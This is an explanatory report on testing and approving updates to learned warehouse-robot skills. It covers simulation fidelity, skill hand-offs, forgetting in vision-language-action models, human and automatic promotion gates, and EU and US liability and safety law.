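Simulation makes it practical to run thousands of trials without risking injury. Its value for approving an update depends on how well the results match a real robot's. Researchers usually report Pearson's correlation coefficient r, which is 1 when simulated and real success rates lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

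*MolmoSpaces* (2026), *WorldComposer* (2026) and *DREAM* (2026) report such comparisons for simulated scenes. *MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also compares how often robots broke safety rules. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) instead uses a world model, a learned model that generates video of what would follow from the robot's actions.

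| Source | What it compared | r for success | Other findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MolmoSpaces* | Picking, with results from 752 real tasks | 0.96 | Positive but less certain for opening and closing |
| *WorldComposer* | Four policies on three tasks | 0.91 | Simulated rates close to real ones |
| *DREAM* | Three policies on each of two tasks | 0.98 and 0.99 | Simulated rates mostly 7 to 14 points too low |
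| Peng and colleagues | Three policies under 12 combinations of policy and conditions | 0.91 | r = 0.09 for the rate of safety violations |
| *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* | One policy under different changes to the scene | 0.86 | Predicted rates too low |

These correlations are encouraging, but the deployer has a harder question to answer. A simulator that always showed half the real success rate would still correlate perfectly with real results. Policies of very different quality are also easy to rank, whereas a candidate may differ from the incumbent by only a few points. In *DREAM*, the simulator's error varied by about 7 points between policies, more than the 5-point fall in the packing example. With only three policies, a high correlation could also arise by chance. Three pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers would have a correlation of at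 least 0.98 about 6% of the time.

A simulator's errors may be more alike for two versions of the same skill, and would then partly cancel out when the versions are compared. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) partly supports this. For one toy-packing policy, both simulated and real success peaked after 5,000 training steps and fell significantly by 7,000. A simulator that reproduces such a decline could reveal a bad update, although the researchers ran only 16 to 27 episodes for each saved version.

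Peng and colleagues found that task success rates in simulation closely matched those in real runs, but safety violation rates showed almost no relationship. Part of the mismatch may come from small samples, with 30 runs per combination in each setting, and from differences in scoring, since a program checked the rules in simulation while a human operator judged the real runs. Some unsafe behaviour did appear in both, such as a robot knocking over an object before opening a drawer. Simulation can therefore help to find hazards, but it is not yet a reliable way to estimate how often they will occur.

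In Peng and colleagues' simulated tests, between 6% and 21% of each fine-tuned policy's successful runs broke a safety rule. Two policies succeeded almost equally often, at 32.0% and 31.8%, but their violation rates were 23.8% and 17.5%.

A violation rate can also rise because the robot does more work. Fine-tuning made the SmolVLA model less likely to break a rule once it had touched an object. But the fine-tuned model touched objects much more often, so violations rose from 16.8% to 37.3% of all runs. A deployer needs both the violation rate after contact and the rate across all runs, because the first describes how carefully the robot handles objects and the second is closer to what nearby workers experience.

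### Where world models fail

World models are attractive because nobody has to build every object and its physics by hand. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, found that their model preserved the ranking of policies and imitated arm movements well, but struggled with realistic object interaction. *RoboWorld* (2026) also identifies contact between objects, which is the most important part of a grasp attempt, as a key limitation.

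Automatic scoring can add its own errors. *RoboWorld* includes examples in which an AI model scored a task as complete or nearly complete, even though the scene barely changed in the generated video it was scoring. A deployer that uses automatic scoring should have people check a sample of the scores, including those for apparent successes.

*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven world models. The main comparison ran five policies on 20 two-arm tasks, with a conventional simulator as the reference. The best world model's success rates correlated with the simulator's at 0.597. A second run of the simulator correlated with the first at 0.942, so randomness explains only a small part of the gap. None of the seven models reliably reproduced the stage of the task at which each policy failed.

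They also selected 60 pairs of similar scenes where a policy's success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points between the two scenes. In 95.2% of comparisons, the world models understated the change. Selecting large changes makes understatement more likely, but some errors were extreme. When a bottle was turned another 20 degrees, one policy's success rate in the reference simulator fell from 100% to 0%. Four world models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a fall of only 20 points. A promotion gate that relied on any of these models could approve a skill that fails when items arrive at a slightly different angle.

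Predictions were much more accurate in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), where predicted success rates differed from real ones by an average of 2.41 percentage points. But *GigaWorld-1* (2026) shows that world models can overestimate success on some subtasks and underestimate it on others, so a deployer can't correct the predictions by adding the same number of points to each one. The deployer has to check a world model against real trials of its own tasks, and repeat the check when those tasks change.

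For now, simulation seems most useful for rejecting clearly bad candidates and finding situations to test on the real robot. Snyder and colleagues cite methods that combine a few real trials with many simulated ones, but note that these methods don't address how to compare policies.

### Conditions outside the test set

The sample-size calculations are valid only if the trials resemble the work the robot will do. Suppose 5% of the warehouse's items are glossy bags and the test set contains none. If the candidate succeeds on 90% of everything else, its overall success rate could be from 85.5% to 90.5%, depending on how it handles the bags. More trials with the same test items wouldn't narrow this range.

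The deployer also cannot assume that a new version has the same weak points as the old one. Peng and colleagues kept the safety rules the same while changing the target's appearance, its position, the background and the wording of the instruction, and found that different policies had different weaknesses. Rephrasing the instruction almost eliminated safe success for one policy, while changes to the background and the target were the most damaging for another. A test set built around the old version's known failures could easily miss those of the new one.

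Simulation can widen the range of conditions a trial covers. The Google DeepMind researchers edited images to add unfamiliar objects and hazards, and reproduced some of the unsafe behaviour they found on real robots. In one edited scene, they told a robot to put a pink brush in a bowl, and it reached for a banana, a more familiar object, instead. But this method depends on a person or a program proposing the right scene, and on the world model correctly predicting what follows.

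The safety rules can have gaps too. Peng and colleagues count a run as safe if it broke none of the rules they had written. If no rule covers a carton left halfway over the edge of a shelf, the run can pass even though the carton may later fall on someone.

A deployer can reduce these gaps by recording the items, positions and lighting conditions at its site, adding any missing ones to the test set, and keeping every past failure in it. It should also define which conditions the approval covers, so that a new type of packaging requires new trials before the robot handles it near people.

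## Whether a change to one skill stays in that skill

A deployer who tests a new grasp skill on its own assumes that the change affects only that skill. In *Evolving Skill Modules*, Qin and colleagues give the main reason to expect this. Each of their modules has its own weights, so retraining one leaves the others unchanged. But the lift skill still has to work with the object however the grasp skill leaves it in the fingers, and on many newer robots the skills share a single set of weights, so retraining one can change the others. Depending on how far a change spreads, an update may need a few hundred grasps in a test bin or new trials of everything the robot does.

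### How a better grasp can make the lift fail

Suppose the new version picks up soft bags by a corner, while the old one held them in the middle. It drops fewer bags when tested alone, so it passes. But each bag now hangs to one side, and the lift skill, which was trained only on bags held in the middle, swings it into the edge of the bin. The lift skill's weights haven't changed, but it fails because it now starts from a state that its training never included.

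Lee, Lim and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Skill Chaining for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Terminal State Regularization*, describe the problem in terms of sets. Let T be the states in which successful grasps end, and I the states from which lift succeeds. The hand-off is reliable only if

T ⊆ I.

Retraining grasp changes T, but nothing adjusts I to match. If the software starts lift whenever an item is between the fingers, it will also start lift when the bag is badly held.

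The success rate for packing is the success rate for grasping multiplied by the rate at which the rest of the task succeeds after a successful grasp. In an invented example, an update raises the first rate from 92% to 97% but lowers the second from 98% to 85%. A test of grasping alone shows a gain of 5 points, while the success rate for packing falls from about 90% to 82%.

Real updates to one skill could greatly raise or lower the success of the whole task. When Qin and colleagues swapped versions of the reach skill in *Regression Test Selection*, the effect on the whole task ranged from a gain of 55 points to a loss of 59. On another task, an unusually good version of a skill made no difference when that skill came last.

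A later skill can fail even if the object is in a good position. *BOSS* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied changes that make no physical difference to the next skill but are visible to its camera. For example, one skill puts a potato in a bowl and the next moves the bowl to a cabinet. The bowl is as easy to move as before, but the second skill had trained only with empty bowls. The researchers took 44 simulated single-skill tasks, changed one such detail in each, and tested four learning methods, whose average performance fell by 67%, 35%, 34% and 54%. Training on a larger and more varied set of demonstrations didn't solve the problem. The changes were random rather than the results of real updates, so the figures are better evidence of how fragile learned skills are than of how much damage a typical update does.

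Yang and colleagues also point out that such an effect lasts until a later skill reverses it, so it can leave the next skill unaffected and disturb the one after. Testing grasp together with lift is therefore not enough. The deployer should run packing, restocking and sorting to the end, with several items in a row, because how the robot places one item changes what it sees when it places the next. These runs also test the hand-off from reach to grasp, since the new version of grasp may need reach to stop somewhere else. The deployer can leave out a task that doesn't use grasp if the task's skills share no weights with grasp and it doesn't handle anything that grasp has left behind.

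### Matching the end of one skill to the start of the next

One way to make lift work from every state in which grasp ends is to retrain it on those states. Lee and colleagues warn that this gets harder with each skill in the sequence, because a lift skill that can start from more states also tends to end in more, and place then has to handle an even wider range.

Their own method, T-STAR, also changes how grasp ends. An extra network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish states from which lift has succeeded from states in which grasp ends. During training, grasp earns more reward for finishing in a state that the discriminator rates as a good start for lift. The full reward is

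R = λ₁R_task + λ₂R_demo + λ₃D(s).

R_task measures success at the skill, R_demo measures resemblance to a fixed set of expert demonstrations, and D(s) is the discriminator's score, which counts only when the skill finishes successfully. The λ values set their relative weights. In simulated furniture assembly, T-STAR reached 56% success on a chair and 87% on a table, compared with 0% and 59% for a method that only widened the starting states.

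An end state that suits the next skill may still cause trouble two skills later. *Value-Informed Skill Chaining for Policy Learning of Long-Horizon Tasks with Surgical Robot* (2023) therefore proposes ending each skill in a state from which all the remaining skills are likely to succeed.

These methods prepare one particular set of skills to work together. Qin and colleagues note in *Regression Test Selection* that the methods prevent bad transitions within a sequence but don't address whether to admit a retrained skill later. T-STAR, for example, trains all the skills of a task together. If the maker retrains grasp a year later without the extra reward, nothing keeps its end states close to the starting states that lift can handle. Yang and colleagues add that the earlier methods left camera images out of the skills' inputs. When the inputs include images, restoring a familiar starting state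 could mean undoing an earlier step, such as taking the potato back out of the bowl.

The idea does suggest a quick first check. The maker could record the states from which lift has succeeded and measure how many of the candidate's end states resemble one of them. Engineers could then test the hand-offs with poor matches first. A good match would be weaker evidence, because two states with the same gripper position can look quite different to a camera.

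### When a clock decides the hand-off

The hand-off also depends on the rule that stops one skill and starts the next. The clearest experiment on this is the one in *Evolving Skill Modules* where a clock rotated control among four policies, switching every 62 steps regardless of what the robot had achieved. The two simulated arms had 500 steps to fit the peg into the hole.

Averaged over four runs each, the rotation kept only 2.3% of the goals it reached, compared with 73.4% for a single policy. The worst single-policy run kept 51.9%, above the 3.4% kept by the best rotation run. The exact test gives p = 0.029, the lowest value possible with four runs in each group, or 0.057 after correction for a second comparison. The rotating policies did reach the goal in 28.0% of episodes, but most of these episodes then failed after the clock switched control to a policy that didn't preserve the finished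 task.

To test this explanation, Qin and colleagues reran the trained policies with one new rule: the first policy to reach the goal kept control until the end.

| Training run | Goals held to the end, clock | Goals held to the end, control kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 14 | 5 of 9 |
| 2 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 13 |
| 3 | 0 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| 4 | 0 of 27 | 15 of 25 |

The share rose in every run, and average task success rose from 3.3% to 26.7%. Four runs are too few for statistical significance, since even improvement in all four gives p = 0.125. But the weights were identical under both rules, so the comparison is good evidence that the hand-off caused much of the loss. It covers only one task, though, and doesn't show that dividing a task into separate skills is a mistake.

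An update that changes a skill's timing can break a task even if the skill works when tested alone. Suppose the new grasp skill takes three seconds instead of two, but the packing program starts the lift skill after two and a half. The robot then starts lifting before its fingers have closed. After an update that changes how long a skill takes or when it stops, the deployer should retest every task that uses the skill, starting with any that move to the next skill after a fixed time.

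### Skills that share one model

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction in words and produces motor commands. When a robot runs on a single VLA, "grasp the bag" and "fold the towel" are instructions to the same network, so fine-tuning it for bags also changes the weights it uses to fold towels. Researchers call a severe loss of earlier abilities *catastrophic forgetting*.

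Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, tested on real robot arms whether learning new tasks affects performance on earlier ones. They fine-tuned π0.5 on five one-arm tasks, one after another, and then scored it on all five, where 100 means that the robot completed every step of the task. They compared the fine-tuned model with a separate model for each task, a model trained on all the tasks at once, and a model trained with *replay*, which mixes some old demonstrations into each round of training.

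| Task, in training order | Separate models | One model, new data only | One model, with replay | One model, all tasks at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack bowls | 100 | 20 | 100 | 97.5 |
| Hang a cup | 97.5 | 0 | 95 | 95 |
| Press a button | 100 | 20 | 100 | 33.3 |
| Fold a towel | 52 | 32 | 96 | 92 |
| Push a box | 85 | 85 | 95 | 95 |
| Average | 86.9 | 31.4 | 97.2 | 82.6 |

Trained only on new data, the model learned each task and then forgot most of it. Testing only the newest skill would have given a score of 85 and not revealed the forgetting. On five two-arm tasks, the average was 38.3 without replay and 97.2 with it. The researchers list a single random seed, so chance could explain the smaller differences in the table, but it could hardly explain a fall from 97.5 to 0.

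Replay prevented forgetting, on average, with a store equal to only 2% of one task's demonstrations, or about ten recordings shared among all the earlier tasks. How often training used the store mattered more than its size. Average performance on earlier tasks fell 21 points when one training batch in twenty came from the store, but rose 1.5 points when one in five did. At one in two, performance on earlier tasks rose further, but the model learned new tasks less well.

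Zhu and colleagues also found that an update can disturb old skills for a reason that has little to do with forgetting. The model produces numbers on a standard scale, and other software converts them into movements using the range of motion in the training data. If the maker recalculates that range from new demonstrations, a number that used to move the gripper 10 cm might now move it 5 cm. Keeping the first task's scale throughout worked best in their tests. A deployer should treat a change of scale as a change to every skill on the model, even if the weights stay the same.

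### Studies that found little forgetting

Two studies from March 2026 seem much more reassuring. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) tested large pretrained models in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms. Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, found almost no forgetting on the same benchmark without using any old data. The table shows the average change in performance on earlier tasks as training continued, which the two studies calculate slightly differently.

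| Study and setting | Training method | Change on earlier tasks, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, real arms | Imitation, new data only | −81.0 (one arm), −68.6 (two arms) |
| | Imitation with replay | +1.5, +1.9 |
| *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models*, simulation | Imitation, new data only | −69.6 (π0), −75.2 (GR00T N1.5) |
| | Imitation with replay | +0.7, −0.4 |
| Hu and colleagues, simulation | Trial and error, with LoRA | −0.3 |
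| | Imitation, with LoRA | −78.7 |
| | Trial and error, without LoRA | −40.9 |

LoRA and trial and error both help keep a change to one skill from affecting others, but neither was enough alone. LoRA freezes the original weights W₀ and trains only a small correction, so that the new weights are W = W₀ + BA, where B and A are much smaller matrices. In Hu and colleagues' main experiments, the correction had about 100 million parameters, compared with 7 billion in the model. This form of correction limits how unevenly training can change the network. Trial and error shifts behaviour gradually because it can only strengthen actions that the model already takes sometimes, whereas imitation pushes the model towards the demonstrated action however unlikely it was before.

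Zhu and colleagues argue that simulation understates forgetting because its tasks resemble one another, the models may have been pretrained on the benchmark, and researchers often calculate the movement scale from tasks the robot hasn't yet learned. These concerns are reasonable, but simulated studies that used imitation on new data alone found losses about as large as those on real arms. The results seem to disagree mostly because the training methods differed. Warehouse robots are routinely trained to imitate new demonstrations, which causes severe forgetting unless the maker adds old data. Training a real arm by trial and error instead takes many attempts, and the arm will drop things during some of them.

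Fine-tuning can also damage abilities that no robot task tests directly. In *TwinBrainVLA* (2026), training on robot data alone cut one model's score on a test of visual understanding from 88.87% to 0.04%. Mixing in an equal amount of general question-and-answer data did not prevent the damage. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, replacing trial and error with imitation reduced success on tasks outside the training sequence from 57.1% to 1.1%. If the warehouse relies on the model to follow instructions for items nobody has demonstrated, those instructions belong in the test set.

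When skills share a model, the deployer has to retest every task the model performs, even those unrelated to the update. Replay makes a loss of skill less likely but doesn't remove the need to check. When Zhu and colleagues alternated one-arm and two-arm tasks, the two-arm skills deteriorated badly under replay settings that had worked before, because training on one arm taught the model to keep the other still. They had to use old data more often and favour two-arm examples, which brought the average loss to 2.7 points. The deployer should probably run the longest tests on tasks that use an arm, a sensor or a movement missing from the new data.

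A collapse takes far fewer trials to detect than a small decline. If a skill has fallen from 95% to 20%, ten trials with a pass mark of seven successes will almost always reveal it, and a skill still at 95% would fail that test only about once in 1,000 times. A deployer could run ten trials of every task after each update and save the long comparisons for tasks where losing a few points matters. Some losses are also easy to repair. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models* reports that a few more training steps restored skills that seemed lost, although the repaired model is another version and needs its own tests.

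Makers can also separate the skills again by giving each task its own added parameters, so that training on one task can't alter the weights used for another. Hu and colleagues tested a method that does this and found no forgetting, with average success only 0.8 to 1.6 points below that of their preferred method. A change to grasp can still affect lift, however, because lift has to start from wherever grasp stops.

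### Better on average, worse on familiar cases

An average can rise while the robot gets worse at work it used to do well. Let a be the share of cases that the old version handled and the new one fails, and b the share where the reverse happens. Then

new success rate − old success rate = b − a.

If success rises from 90% to 93%, the share of cases that used to succeed and now fail (a) could be anywhere from zero to 7%. The share that used to fail and now succeed (b) would be three percentage points higher than a. Work on *backward-compatible* models, which aims to keep updates from breaking what people and other software already rely on, treats a as a separate measure of quality. The cases counted in a are often called negative flips.

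In an extreme case from the table of one-arm tasks, replacing the five separate models with the one trained on everything at once would lower the average score by only 4 points, but it would raise towel folding by 40 points and lower button pressing by 67. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, Robo-COP raised average success across ten tasks. But on the three tasks that the original policy could already do without help, Robo-COP succeeded in 80.0% of trials, compared with 89.3% for the system whose policy never changed. Robo-COP kept the original weights on one of those three tasks, so new weights can't explain the whole difference.

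Counting negative flips is harder for a robot than for a program that always gives the same answer to the same image. If a single version succeeds 90% of the time and fails at random, two runs of it will show a success followed by a failure in 9% of cases. A few flips in paired trials therefore prove little. The deployer can instead group the trials by item and task, repeat them within each group, and set a minimum success rate for every group that the old version handled well. The groups that people rely on most should get the most trials, even if they make up a small part of the work.

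### People who have learned the old behaviour

Workers learn what a robot does badly and arrange their own work around it. In an invented example, 5% of items are glossy bags. The old grasp skill always fails on them, so a worker has learned to take them out by hand, and the robot handles everything else. An update lets the robot grasp 80% of the bags but makes it drop 2% of the other items, with no visible pattern. If the robot worked alone, its success rate would rise from 95% to about 97%. With the worker still removing the bags, unexpected failures rise from almost none to about 2% of all items. The robot and worker together therefore do worse than before, at least until the worker learns to predict the drops, which may be impossible if they are random.

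People also come to rely on how a robot moves. A worker may know that the arm pauses before it turns towards the walkway, and use the pause to reach past it. A faster version without the pause can score higher in every trial and still startle the worker into dropping a carton. A separate safety layer should still limit the speed and force of any contact, but it can't prevent the worker from being startled. In a hand-over, a person who expects the robot to hold on until they pull may not be ready for a version that lets go at the first touch.

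None of the robot experiments described above measured how workers respond to a new version, so the size of this effect in warehouses is uncertain. Robo-COP can mark its outdated notes for retesting after an update, but nobody can do the same for a worker's habits.

The deployer can at least record what people see and respond to, such as the arm's path, pauses, speed and the moment it releases an item, and compare the old and new versions on these as well as on success rate. If any of them changes, even if the success rate doesn't, every task that people share with the robot needs a new trial with the workers who normally do it, after somebody has told them what is different. The maker can make such changes less frequent by giving extra weight in training to cases the old version handled well, though this may limit the improvement that prompted the update.

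## Who has the authority to change a robot's skills

Nobody sees every effect of an update, so there is a reasonable case for giving the decision to any of several parties. The maker of the grasp skill can measure whether retraining has damaged towel folding, but only people at the warehouse know that a worker reaches past the arm whenever it pauses. The law is fairly clear about who must pay or put things right after an accident, but much less clear about who may refuse a new version beforehand.

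### The case for each decision-maker

The maker has the training data, the people who understand the method, and records from every robot that runs the skill. If it has 500 robots each working eight hours a day, they complete 100,000 hours in 25 days. If they seriously injure nobody in that time, the maker can say with 95% confidence that the serious injury rate is below about 3 per 100,000 hours. A warehouse with twenty robots would need 625 working days to reach the same conclusion. But the maker also earns money from new versions, and its fleet average is weak evidence of the risk at a site where the walkway runs unusually close to the arm.

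The integrator wrote the workplace risk assessment, so it is well placed to notice when an update makes one of the assumptions false, such as the one about cartons and the walkway. But its contract may end once the robot is working, and the deployer may then have nobody to ask about later updates.

The deployer is usually responsible for the workers, and it knows the items, the shifts and the building. It loses output if it refuses a good update and puts its own staff at risk if it accepts a bad one, so it has reason to consider both risks. Its main difficulty is testing, because a company with two robots can hardly spare them for the hundreds of trials needed to detect a small loss in performance. A manager who is behind on orders may also approve a faster version too readily.

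Workers beside the robot risk injury from a bad update, and they may notice changes that no test records, such as a missing pause. But they can't detect a fault that occurs once in 10,000 grasps, so it makes little sense to ask them to approve the model's weights. It would be better to tell them about each new version before it runs, let any of them stop the robot, and require the deployer to answer their objections.

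An outside assessor gains nothing from the release and can compare several makers, but fully assessing every round of fine-tuning would take too long if the maker retrains each month. Regulators and assessors are probably more useful if they approve a plan in advance and then inspect a sample of the records.

An automatic gate applies the same rule at all times, regardless of the delivery schedule. In *Evolving Skill Modules*, Qin and colleagues distinguish such a gate from a model registry, which only records a promotion decision made elsewhere. But a person still has to choose the gate's tests and pass marks, and whoever can edit them has much of the real authority.

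### Human sign-off and automatic gates

Some researchers leave the decision to a person who watches the robot. In *Robot Learning on the Job* (2023), Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues described such a system, called Sirius. The robot works by itself while an operator watches and takes over when it seems about to fail. The researchers then retrain the policy on the recordings. They give more weight to the operator's corrections and little to the moments just before a takeover, when the operator had evidently stopped trusting the robot. The next version works under the same supervision, and the operator steps in less often as the policy improves. Sirius raised success rates by 8% in simulation and 27% on real robots compared with the best earlier methods.

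Qin and colleagues describe a system in which human overseers decide how much autonomy each version receives. One advantage is that a version gains independence gradually, as it succeeds at real work. But an operator has to watch all the time, and their attention is likely to drift as failures become rarer. The results measure task success, so they don't show how often an operator would stop a dangerous movement in time.

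AgenticRobotics, which Qin and colleagues also discuss, automates the decision to promote a version. It trains and evaluates versions in an automatic cycle, promotes one only on recorded evidence, and measures how often it promotes one wrongly. However, it chooses among versions during development, and Qin and colleagues found no reported way to reverse a bad promotion later.

Adding a human reviewer to a gate helps only if the two rely on different evidence. Suppose each misses 20% of dangerous versions. If their mistakes are independent, 4% of dangerous versions get past both. If the reviewer just reads the gate's report and agrees with it, 20% still do. A second check also blocks more good updates. If the gate wrongly rejects 20% of them and the reviewer independently rejects 10%, only 72% are approved.

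The reviewer should concentrate on what the gate doesn't measure, such as whether the arm now crosses a walkway. It seems reasonable to let the gate block a version by itself, but not approve one for work near people. Wrongly blocking a version normally reduces output somewhat, and a person can review the decision the next day.

### When someone who changes a robot becomes its manufacturer

From 20 January 2027, a deployer that substantially modifies a machine will take on the manufacturer's duties under the European Union's Machinery Regulation. It will have to assess whether the machine conforms, declare on its own responsibility that it does, and keep the technical file for at least ten years.

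Importers and distributors face a lower threshold. They become manufacturers if they sell a machine under their own name or modify one already on the market so that its compliance "might be affected". An integrator that resells robots and installs its own grasp skill could meet the second condition even if the change needs no new guard. A new grasp skill can clearly affect whether the robot drops a piece it is holding, and the Regulation's requirements for control systems call for particular attention to preventing this.

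It isn't always obvious who the original manufacturer is. A bare robot arm can't perform a specific application, so its maker may sell it as partly completed machinery. The integrator that adds the gripper, software and protective devices is then the manufacturer of the complete machine. An update does not count as a substantial modification if the manufacturer foresaw or planned it. Here the manufacturer is probably the integrator, so a skill company's retraining plans would exempt an update only if the integrator had included them in its risk assessment.

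National authorities can request the source code or programming logic in the technical file when they need it to check compliance. But the Regulation defines source code as written in a programming language that people can understand, and a list of weights doesn't meet that definition. So an authority investigating a learned skill would probably rely much more on test records.

Article 25 of the AI Act has a similar rule on modifying high-risk AI. A deployer becomes the provider, and takes on the provider's duties, if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then cooperate and supply information, unless it had clearly ruled out changing its system into a high-risk one. Since the 2026 omnibus, Article 25 probably no longer applies to most skills that are high-risk only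 because of their role in a machine, for the same reason as Article 43(4). It could still matter if a warehouse retrained its robot's vision model to rate how fast employees work, because monitoring and evaluating workers is a separate high-risk use under Annex III.

### Liability for updates and for missing updates

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable when a defective product injures someone, even if they weren't negligent. It covers products that enter the market or go into service after 8 December 2026, and EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December as the deadline for countries to put it into national law. Earlier robots normally remain under the 1985 rules. But according to the recitals in the text published by the Council of the EU, a product counts as newly supplied when an update substantially modifies it. Such an update could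 therefore bring an old robot under the new rules.

The Directive treats software as a product. Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that a defect probably arose after the sale. They lose this defence if the defect comes from one of the following within their control:

- software, including an update
- the lack of an update necessary to maintain safety
- a substantial modification
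- a digital service that the product needs in order to work

A manufacturer has control if it supplies an update, is able to supply one, or consents to someone else supplying one. The warehouse robot's manufacturer therefore probably keeps control for as long as it has a working connection to the robot, even if it never sends an update.

Suppose the maker learns that its robot's grasp skill drops cartons heavier than 8 kg. It trains a safer version but doesn't release it, and a falling carton injures a worker. The maker can't avoid liability by arguing that the danger became apparent only after the sale. If the maker sent the update and the warehouse never installed it, the maker shouldn't be liable for the missing update, according to the recitals. It could still be liable if the original skill was defective when it sold the robot, because the warehouse's omission doesn't reduce the maker's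 liability to the injured person. A court may reduce compensation if the injured person was negligent, but a warehouse worker doesn't normally decide which updates to install.

None of this requires a maker to supply updates. A better version also doesn't by itself make the earlier one defective, so a maker can release an improved grasp skill without admitting that the old one was unsafe.

A worker without access to the weights or test results would find it hard to prove that a learned skill was defective. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, including documents it has to compile for the case. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes the product was defective. It presumes the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, and the recitals give the example of missing logs that the law requires.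 If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the worker only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The company can try to rebut each of these presumptions, which is much easier if it has kept complete version and test records.

A maker might also argue that nobody could have discovered the fault in time. This defence depends on the most advanced knowledge available while the product was under the maker's control, not on what the maker knew. It looks weak when a few hundred ordinary trials would have revealed the regression, and stronger when the failure is rare and occurs in conditions that nobody had reason to test. Individual countries may restrict the defence.

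Several companies can be liable for the same injury, including the robot's manufacturer and the company that made its skill model. An injured worker can claim the full amount from any of them, and no contract can limit that right. Companies have more freedom in their contracts with each other, so a robot maker may agree not to recover its costs from a small software company. It could then end up paying for that company's bad update.

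The Directive covers injuries to people but not damage to property used exclusively for work. If a robot running a new version crushes the warehouse's stock but hurts nobody, the deployer has to rely on its contract or other national law for compensation.

### Security updates

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of connected products. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any flaw that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours, and to inform affected users. This duty also covers products sold before that date. Most other duties begin on 11 December 2027 and will apply to robots already on the market by then only if somebody substantially modifies them afterwards.

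Manufacturers will have to supply security updates separately from functionality updates where technically feasible. A warehouse should then be able to fix a weak password system without having to accept a new grasp skill. Separation may be impossible if the weakness is in the skill itself. For example, if attackers can confuse the robot with a printed pattern, the repair may require retraining. The security update is then also a new skill version and needs the same trials as any other.

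Automatic security updates will be the default where appropriate, and users must be able to turn off or postpone them. The recitals exclude products for industrial environments where an automatic update could interfere with operations. A warehouse robot would therefore often not need to install updates automatically, but its maker must still make security updates available without delay.

The Act gives deployers less help with rollback. Each security update must remain available for at least ten years, or for the rest of the support period if that is longer. A maker may keep a public archive of old software versions but doesn't have to. After releasing a substantially modified version, a maker may fix security flaws only in that version, provided that customers can move to it free of charge and without paying to adapt their hardware or software. Retesting a skill probably doesn't count as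 adapting the software. A deployer that stays with a trusted old version could therefore lose security fixes, or have to pay for new trials to get them.

### What employers owe their workers

The deployer keeps its duties as an employer, whatever the maker promises. Under the EU's 1989 framework directive on safety at work, employers must assess risks, including those from the equipment they choose, and hiring outside experts doesn't relieve them of responsibility. They must also consult workers about new technology and train them when equipment changes. The EU's separate directive on work equipment calls for special inspections of some kinds of equipment after events that could make it unsafe, such as modification work. An employer that lets a new skill run without considering its risks would struggle to show that it had met these duties, even though neither directive mentions neural network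 weights.

National law can give workers more influence. German works councils, for example, have a right of co-determination over how an employer carries out health and safety rules. This right may let them negotiate a procedure for all skill updates instead of objecting to each one.

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration has no standard specifically for industrial robots, but the general duty clause requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. If a maker warns customers that a version drops heavy cartons, a customer that keeps using it near a walkway would struggle to argue that the hazard was not recognised. Workers' compensation normally prevents injured employees from suing their employer for negligence, so they have a strong reason to sue the robot's maker instead.

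### A maker pushes an update that the deployer has not tested

None of the EU laws described above gives a business a general right to approve each functionality update before it runs. The deployer has to get that right through its contract, or through a design that prevents updates from being installed without someone at the site. Without that right, the maker could install a new grasp skill overnight, and the morning shift could find that the arm no longer pauses before it turns. The maker may be liable if the update injures someone, but the deployer will have lost the chance to prevent the injury by refusing the update.

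Makers of industrial robots have traditionally given customers practical control over updates. On Universal Robots' arms, a technician can load new control software from a USB stick, and the customer can postpone an update by not installing it. A manual for an earlier generation of these arms warns users to check their programs after an upgrade, because the upgrade might change the robot's path. ABB's IRC5 controller can store several complete software systems, so a technician can restart the robot with an earlier one. However, these features don't oblige the maker to support the old version.

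Owners of consumer products often have less control. In the Model 3 manual, Tesla tells owners to install updates as soon as they are available and says they can't return to an earlier version. In February 2021, The Verge reported that an update had made some Roomba vacuum cleaners navigate erratically and that iRobot expected the fix to take several weeks. Erratic navigation in a vacuum cleaner is mostly a nuisance, but giving owners so little control over updates would be much more dangerous for an arm that lifts car batteries.

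The deployer has even less control over a hosted model, because the provider can replace the weights on its own computers without installing anything at the warehouse. The contract should therefore specify the exact weights, not just the model name, and forbid the provider from replacing them without the deployer's consent.

Requiring the deployer's consent can be dangerous when the current version is unsafe. If the maker discovers that a skill sometimes crushes hands, it shouldn't have to wait for the deployer to reply before acting. A sensible contract could let the maker disable a skill or lower its speed limit at once, provided the robot first reaches a safe position, but still require the deployer's approval for any new behaviour.

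### A deployer retrains a skill itself

The opposite conflict arises when the maker's grasp skill fails on glossy bags and the deployer fine-tunes it on 200 of its own demonstrations. The maker's trials and 100,000 hours of fleet experience used the old weights, so they are no longer evidence that this robot is safe. The maker can reasonably withdraw its assurance about the skill's performance, but it is still responsible for the parts of the robot that the deployer didn't change.

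The legal position depends on whether the change is a substantial modification and whether the maker agreed to it.

| Change | Manufacturer's duties under the Machinery Regulation | Who is likely to be liable for an injury under the Directive |
|---|---|---|
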